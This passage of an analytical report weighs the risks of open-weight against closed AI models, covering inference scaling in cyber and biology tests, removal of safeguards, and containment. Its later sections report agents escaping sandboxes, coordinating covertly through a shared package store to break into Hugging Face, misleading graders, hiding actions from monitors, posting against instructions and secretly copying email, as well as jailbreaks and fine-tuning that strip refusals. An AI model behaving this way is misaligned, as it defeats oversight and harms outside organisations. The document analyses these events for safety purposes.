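The upper figures rise steeply, so whether the true gap is four months or eight matters a lot. The calculation also assumes that the exchange rate holds for current reasoning models, which already use a lot of inference and may be closer to the point where gains flatten. It assumes that open-weight models use extra tokens as effectively as closed ones do. And it attributes the frontier's progress entirely to more training compute and better algorithms, although closed models have also improved by reasoning for longer.

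The gap in training compute between the leading companies and their open-weight rivals is much larger than the differences in the table, which describes how far the frontier moved in a given time. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a figure it marks as speculative, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, about one-sixteenth as many. Yet V3.2, released almost four months later, scored 146.5 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5. DeepSeek must have made up for most of the missing compute in other ways, such as better algorithms or training data.

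DeepSeek-V3.2 also offers a rough check on the exchange rate. DeepSeek reported that a version that reasons at greater length matched Gemini 3 Pro on some benchmarks with about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Gemini 3 Pro is 7 ECI points ahead of the standard V3.2, close to the average difference between open and closed models. Roughly doubling the tokens therefore made up for a typical gap on those benchmarks, which fits the first row of the table. The same increase might not work across all the benchmarks in the index.

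Extra inference had a larger effect in cyber tests by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises the results. Lyptus measured how long an expert would need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. The trend since 2024 is a doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens had about the same effect as ten months of progress.

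In the same research, open models were 5.7 months behind, or one doubling. If they responded to extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, about 2.5 times more tokens would be enough to catch up. But GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and its owner can give it extra tokens too.

### When closed models get more inference as well

If both sides use m times more inference at the same exchange rate, each side's effective compute grows by a factor of m^a, so the ratio between them stays the same. AISI's results fit this. When it repeated its short cyber tests with the full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, four times the earlier total of 12.5 million, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

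A shared technique can narrow the gap if it makes the task easy enough for all the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which the Israeli company A Security ran seven models inside its own four-agent system. The system gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate in web applications that each had 14 planted weaknesses. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, a difference of one weakness, and the four other closed models did no better than that. None of the closed models came from Anthropic. The leads also showed the models where to look, which gave a stronger model less chance to outperform the others.

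Open-weight models are often cheaper, so users can give them more tokens for the same money. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. At those prices, the money for one Opus run would buy 1.8 times as many tokens from GLM-5.2, or 71 times as many from V4 Pro, and the V4 Pro multiple is larger than any figure in the table above.

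V4 Pro might not make good use of extra tokens, though. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with tokens left. AISI couldn't tell whether such models lack a particular skill or lose track of a long plan. If they lack a skill, more tokens will help little, even with a technique such as recursive self-aggregation.

If a certain level of ability is enough to cause serious harm, open-weight models can cause that harm once they reach it, however far ahead closed models are by then. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. If K3 has a 10% chance on each independent run, twelve runs give it a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^12), about the same as a single run of the best closed model. That closed model would almost certainly succeed if it also had twelve runs, but an attacker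 who needs only one success may not care. The 10% estimate is very uncertain, however, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%.

Researchers at Anthropic believe that an open-weight model has already reached a dangerous level of cyber capability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) find that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. They describe Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, as the first model that could build such sophisticated attacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but its claim is compatible with Epoch's larger gap of six to seven months, because GLM-5.3 can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview and still be less reliable.

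With extra inference, open-weight models reach a given level of performance sooner. On the assumptions in the table, 2.5 to 6.6 times more inference gets them there four months earlier. AISI regards the gap between open-weight and frontier models as time for defenders to prepare, and the shortest gap it measured was also four months.

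## Does open distribution raise the risk of misuse?

Open distribution raises the risk of misuse only where it lets people do harm that they could not do as easily with other tools. Researchers call this marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the extent to which a release increases or decreases a given risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. If a search engine or an older model already gives the same help, the marginal risk is close to zero.

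### Marginal risk when techniques improve

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, but found too little research to estimate that risk for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

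Inference-time techniques complicate the comparison because they change a model's capabilities after it is released. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the best tools already available and a 12% chance with a newly released model. The marginal risk of the release is 2 percentage points. A year later, someone publishes a better search method that raises the chance to 30% with the model but only to 15% with the older tools. The marginal risk of the release is now 15 points.

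If the method had instead raised the chance to 30% with the older tools as well, the release would add no risk, but the attacker would still be 18 points better off. A low marginal risk therefore doesn't mean that the total risk is low. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a series of open-weight releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without any single large step. Ten releases that each add 2 points add 20 in total, even if each looks acceptable compared with the last.

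### Why old downloads become more capable

The owner of a closed model can respond to a new technique by changing the safeguards, banning accounts or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone replace the old one. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to retest a model whenever they change its training, tools or form of release. An outsider's technique can change the risk even when the developer has changed none of these.

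Tests at release can understate what people will eventually do with an open-weight model. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, after testing how dangerous it could become. A few months later, the TTT-Discover team used the same weights to set records in mathematics and GPU programming, with a method that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. Those problems were harmless, and the method needs a precise score to work towards, so the result doesn't show that dangerous abilities would improve as much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes abilities that stay hidden at release as poorly understood in open-weight models.

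Defenders can also apply new techniques to models that have already been downloaded. Whether a technique raises the overall risk therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it, and on how much an attacker must use it to do harm.

### People who need only a few answers

Ord argues that free weights matter less when each task needs a lot of inference, because users still have to pay to run the model. This argument applies to people who have many tasks. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants a few very good answers, such as information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, and who can therefore afford a high cost per answer. If extra inference improves results, more models become good enough for this purpose, including older and weaker ones.

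In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht expects inference scaling to reduce misuse in the short term. Many misuse scenarios involve people with few resources, who would use a cheap tool but could not afford one that makes each task expensive.

When AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt in cyber tests, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 per attempt, a criminal who needs a separate run for each of a million victims would pay $10 million, while one who needs ten attempts at a single valuable target would pay $100. Leicht's argument therefore holds for large-scale misuse, but Ord's exception covers anyone with a single target and a little money.

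Besides money, the risk of detection can limit an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example on published code. On a live system, failed attempts can alert the defenders, so needing hundreds of them is likely to deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

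The few-tasks argument also holds only if the person can recognise a good answer. Someone attacking software can usually tell at once that an answer is wrong, because the attack fails. But a novice with ten conflicting pieces of advice about laboratory work may have no quick way to choose between them.

### More tokens help in cyber tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation used its own private tasks and gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

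The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million (4.3 doublings) adds about 22 points. Another 22 points would take a billion tokens, which would cost about $1,200 at the highest price per run AISI saw. That is expensive for a tester who needs hundreds of runs, but not for an attacker with one valuable target.

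*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the full study behind AISI's later work. It includes ten closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each with five attempts at 71 cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not find the most any of them could do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. That length rose from about two hours of a skilled person's work with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In May 2026, AISI said the longest task in its set was 12 hours, so the higher figure probably involves some extrapolation. The same research found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. If that continues, tests with small token budgets will understate the risk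 from each new model by more than they did for the last.

All these models were closed, but AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests that open-weight models benefit similarly from extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models in other fields. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget grew from the usual maximum to a larger one.

| Test | Usual maximum (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
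|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software tests already had large budgets, so their small gains are not surprising. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, which suggests that they could not tell which was better. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack.

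Feedback on whether an attempt succeeded also helps. In the cyber tests, the model received a notice when it had solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. An attacker on a computer network often gets this feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked.

### How long do safeguards last?

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor copies that people run themselves, so any protection has to be in the weights. The most common protection is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, it answered nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, lists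 more than 8,000 under a search term for models with their refusals removed. Some are probably copies or variants of one another, but with so many available, few people would likely need to remove the refusals themselves.

Wallace and colleagues also asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone trained it for harm. They imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, able to retrain the model extensively but not to build one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to train the model on biology questions and web browsing, and separately on security puzzles.

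In biology, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's tests, and beat it by one point on the other. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference. Neither the retrained model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network tests without hints.

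Extra inference helped little in either field. On two sets of biology questions, majority voting did not improve the score. In cyber, having the model choose between several possible next steps, along with the other methods the team tried, added no more than 4 points. This contrasts with AISI's 2026 results, most likely because newer models are much better at long tasks. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures to poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon, all of which limit what a model can do with more tokens.

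OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests before the release and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published the method and many of the method's weaknesses. For instance, the team used only simple scaffolds. It also did not retrain the other open-weight models in the comparison, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk.

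Testing of this kind is rare. A year after the release, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful retraining before publishing it.

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on the same text after software had removed material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on tests of the dangerous topics and as well as the others on unrelated tests.

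O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

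Developers of safeguards tend to report better results than outsiders find. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often claim that their new defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defence in other researchers' tests resisted only several hundred. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result. They argue that the filtered model's advantage depended on how its weights were represented, not only on the missing knowledge.

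Even 10,000 steps are not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one of O'Brien's retraining runs at about $50. Cost rises roughly in proportion to model size, so the same run on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000. An attacker would also have to find suitable text and know how to use it. Filtering can therefore stop casual misuse, but probably not a determined group with some expertise.

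### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests on a computer can't show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally screen their use. Because the second group had the internet, the trial directly measured marginal risk over ordinary online information.

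Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

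So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

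Other results suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the central tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

The trial provides little evidence that novices would have been much more successful if they had used a model more. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, people who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed. Participants often had trouble getting accurate answers for a specific task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But participants asked the models questions rather than setting up agents or searching over many answers, so the trial did not test most of the techniques that have improved results elsewhere.

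All the models in the trial were closed and dated from mid-2025. Open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated four to eight months, so they had roughly caught up with the trial's models by spring 2026. The trial is therefore a fair guide to how much open-weight models could help novices at that point, but it is a poor guide to how much newer models can help them, or how much any model helps a trained biologist.

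### What is known about real misuse

Many of the best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Once Anthropic found the campaign, it could ban the accounts and warn the organisations.

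According to CBS News, Anthropic later revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News notes that the company could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

Cases of misuse involving open-weight models are harder to find. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected machines. The software sent its requests to a copy of Qwen on a public hosting service, so they passed through a company's machines. If the attackers had run their own copy, no company would have been able to notice the requests.

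Some of the publicised evidence about open models comes from demonstrations. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, took a week to get Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous material about weapons and cyberattacks. It interfered with the model's instructions and did not need to change the weights. Closed models can fail in the same way, so the demonstration shows a weakness in Kimi's safeguards more than a danger specific to open weights. However, Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, would have no way to correct copies that people had already downloaded.

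The number of known cases is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Suppose providers detect one in five cases of misuse of their closed models, while investigators detect one in a hundred cases involving private copies of open models. Ten known cases with closed models would then imply about 50 actual cases, and a single known case with a private copy of an open model would imply about 100. The true detection rates are unknown, so the public record can't show which kind of model people misuse more.

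It does show that keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious misuse. Gomes adds that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards if its owner sells a fine-tuning service. He cites research from 2024 in which this cost less than $0.20 with one of OpenAI's models. His larger objection is that restricting open-weight models may push people towards illegal copies, foreign services and other alternatives where nobody can check what they do. This is plausible for ordinary users who want a cheap or private model. It matters less for people who already intend harm, since they would avoid supervision with or without restrictions.

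### Hugging Face and the case for defenders

Open-weight models can also help people respond to attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack using closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempt to create an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead, according to CBS News.

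Safeguards that judge a request by its content can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker when both send a model the same malicious code and ask the same question about how it works. The attacker can switch to an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed, so strict refusals in closed models may hinder defenders more than attackers. A provider could exempt defenders whose identity it has checked, but it would have to do so before an attack, and it would decide who qualifies.

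More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument in an open letter that July. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Some signatories profit from open models, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them.

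The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models can be useful in an emergency when closed ones refuse. It is weaker evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers overall, because it is one incident and the attackers were agents built on a closed provider's models. It doesn't show how defenders would fare against attackers who use the same open-weight model.

Dario Amodei answered the letter in a post on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights give more people access and increase competition, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". His main example was biology. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while defending against it would be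 "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compared that task with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

Amodei's company sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. However, he proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said these tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous. The laboratory trial does not support the idea that mid-2025 models had already made biological attacks easy for novices, but it does not refute Amodei's claim, which is about more capable models.

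### Where cyber and biology differ

A cyberattacker can often try an attack on a copy of the target, see the result within minutes and have the model try again. In biology, someone has to grow cells or wait for a reaction, and may not be able to tell from a failure which step went wrong. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, and making them may be quick on a computer. If each attempt takes two weeks in a laboratory, a person can make only four in eight weeks, which gives a chance of about 19%.

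Extra inference can improve the plan for a laboratory experiment, but it can't replace the experiment or teach someone to handle equipment. It should therefore help less than it does in cybersecurity, which fits the flat results for gpt-oss on biology questions and the modest benefit in the trial. This could change if models become much better at predicting laboratory results, or if more of the work moves to automated laboratories that a model can direct.

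Defending against software attacks can be faster than defending against biological ones. A software company can sometimes correct a flaw within days and send the correction to every customer, although many are slow to install it. Defenders can also run the same open-weight model with the same technique on their own code and fix the flaws it finds before an attacker exploits them. Biological defence is slower because a new vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people.

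The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one therefore helps defenders more in cyber than in biology. Four to eight months may be enough for software companies to find and fix many of the flaws that the closed model can exploit, if its owner gives them access. It is far too short to build a biological defence that takes years. The evidence that open weights help attackers is stronger in cyber, but a mistaken release would be harder to recover from in biology, because the developer could not withdraw the model while the defence was being built.

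## Who can safely build a new inference-time technique?

The builder of an inference-time technique has to run it on a capable model, often thousands of times, before anyone knows how the model will behave with it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with test runs at OpenAI. Safety therefore depends on how people develop a technique, as well as on who uses it afterwards.

### Five tests for a builder

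To build a new inference-time technique safely, a developer needs to be able to measure how much capability it adds at realistic budgets. This means comparing the model with and without the technique, using the same budget, on both harmful and useful tasks. AISI's cyber tests showed that small budgets can hide the effect.

The builder also has to contain the system during testing, so that it can reach only the machines and data the builder intended. Telling a model to stay within limits is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction.

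Monitorability is how far people or other software can read and check the system's reasoning. It lets a builder notice a harmful plan before the system carries it out, and learn why something went wrong.

Correction means fixing or withdrawing the technique after release in a way that reaches the people who use it. Accountability means that someone outside the organisation can examine the evidence and that the organisation has to respond.

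| Test | Frontier provider | Well-funded open-weight laboratory | University or small firm with downloaded weights | Team building on a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Strong: has the compute, private tests and models without safeguards | Strong for its own model, but can't foresee what others will add | Good for narrow tasks, limited by money and access to private tests | Good for useful tasks, but safeguards may block harmful ones |
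| Containment | Most staff and money, but also the most agents and several failures in 2026 | Could match a provider, with little public evidence either way | Can work entirely offline on a suitable machine | Needs an open connection to the provider |
| Monitorability | Reads its models' full reasoning traces | Reads the traces, and so can everyone else | Reads the traces | Often gets only summaries, or nothing |
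| Correction | Can change or withdraw the technique in its own service | Can publish a new version but not recall the old one | Can update its own code but not other people's copies | Can update its own code, and the provider can cut off the model |
| Accountability | Some outside reviews, largely on the provider's terms | Little outside review on record | Peer review, usually after the experiments are over | The provider's terms of use and monitoring |

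No builder passes all five tests. Downloaded weights make containment and monitoring easier, because a university can disconnect the whole system from the internet and read everything the model writes. A frontier provider has the advantage in measurement and correction.

Small teams don't have to build their own containment either. By October 2026, the AI search company Perplexity had published the code for a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents can run programs. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) summarises tests of the sandbox with nine frontier models. No agent escaped to the host computer, but four of the models got around the network restrictions in 11 of 54 runs. Perplexity then fixed the weakness. Free tools can help, but a team still has to test them with the model it plans to use.

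### The break-in at Hugging Face

Frontier providers' record in 2026 considerably weakens the argument that new techniques should be left to them because they have the staff, money and monitoring software for safe testing.

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

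OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some had impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

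The agents had in effect built a multi-agent scaffold that nobody had designed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some ran experiments that might ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. According to METR, working this way let them reach milestones they could not have reached alone. Many deliberately designed inference-time techniques also use parallel agents, shared notes and long runs.

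OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called the "highly-persistent internal model". Persistence helps with hard tasks, but it also gives a system more chances to get past a barrier. If a barrier stops 99.9% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).

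In a less serious case, a persistent model produced both a benefit and a risk. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement, then posted its results on the public site GitHub, as the contest's instructions asked, even though OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction.

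### Two months of warnings

OpenAI traces the problem to May in its technical report on the incident. Agents in training runs began leaving notes in the package store when they couldn't get files they needed. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the store failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made changes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found a new way through and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

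Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and identified itself publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's detection tools worked at least twice before the break-in, but the people who saw the alarms did not recognise how serious the activity was, and the incident-response leaders did not know the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, it had a suitable safeguard but did not use it where its least restricted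 agents were working.

### Other incidents and two pauses

In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents left a test environment and reached another organisation's systems. Cross also cites an AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

In three of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, separates two kinds of failure. Some models exploited a weakness to escape the test environment. In other cases, testers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open while telling the model it was in a simulation. A model in that position can attack a real company while doing what its testers asked,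 so better training would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the new controls increase the computation for some parts of training by an average of 20%. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

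A small team could bear a 20% surcharge, because the surcharge grows with the size of the experiment. The team could not pay for an investigation on OpenAI's scale, but it would also have far fewer transcripts to investigate.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents only hours before announcing the pause. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information.

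Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. This decision and the two pauses are the best evidence in the providers' favour. Because OpenAI controlled the models, it could stop work on them, which nobody can do with weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But it paused only after agents had got out, and it decided for itself when to start again.

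### Since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the preparations. Teams of agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and had found previously unknown weaknesses that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

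On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published less reassuring findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every issue that affected the safeguards in its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

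Further cases followed in November. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes one internal model that tried to get around network limits and another that tried to mislead automatic graders with false notes. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent wrote the scripts after its context was reset and never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

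The email case matters for context management even if the reset didn't cause the behaviour, because shortening or restarting a conversation can remove information that a model needs to act properly. A builder should check what the system does after a reset, as well as whether its score goes up.

OpenAI has kept releasing models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported on 19 November that GPT-6.2 Astra was out and that the company had admitted what he calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI's disclosures since July don't prove that incidents became more frequent, because the company has been searching its past records for them and would have fewer to report if it hadn't.

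### Who checks the providers?

METR's work on the July incident is the most detailed outside check so far. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit, but took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that it considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

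METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. None of the Chinese laboratories behind the leading open-weight models took part.

An outside check has limited value if nobody has to act on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that companies make the final decision on whether their own models are safe to release. For example, the staff who let the run continue after the June alarm worked for OpenAI, which wanted the results, and no outsider knew there was a decision to make.

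### Do outsiders have a cleaner record?

None of the incidents above involved a university or small firm running downloaded weights. But such teams run far fewer agents, so they would have fewer incidents even if each of their agents were just as dangerous.

If one run in 10,000 leads to a serious breakout, a provider that launches 30,000 agents can expect three and has a 95% chance of at least one. A university that launches 300 has only a 3% chance, so its clean record is almost no evidence that its containment works. Even at the much higher rate of unauthorised actions in the AISI study, 10 in 122, a team that did ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing none.

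Outsiders also tend to use weaker systems, which may be less able to break out, but open-weight models do not reliably stay within limits. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) reports tests by the security company Irregular in which one open-weight model overstepped a restriction in 22 of 30 runs and another in 25, while two closed models each did so in all 30.

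Incidents involving large companies are also more likely to be reported. A break-in by a large company's agents makes international news, while a small team may never find out that its agents probed someone's website. When a team reports no incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it had none or wasn't monitoring for them.

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small AI safety company, had a public failure while testing agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model. It told the agents to find official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began searching the real website of Epoch AI, whose benchmark the problems supposedly came from.

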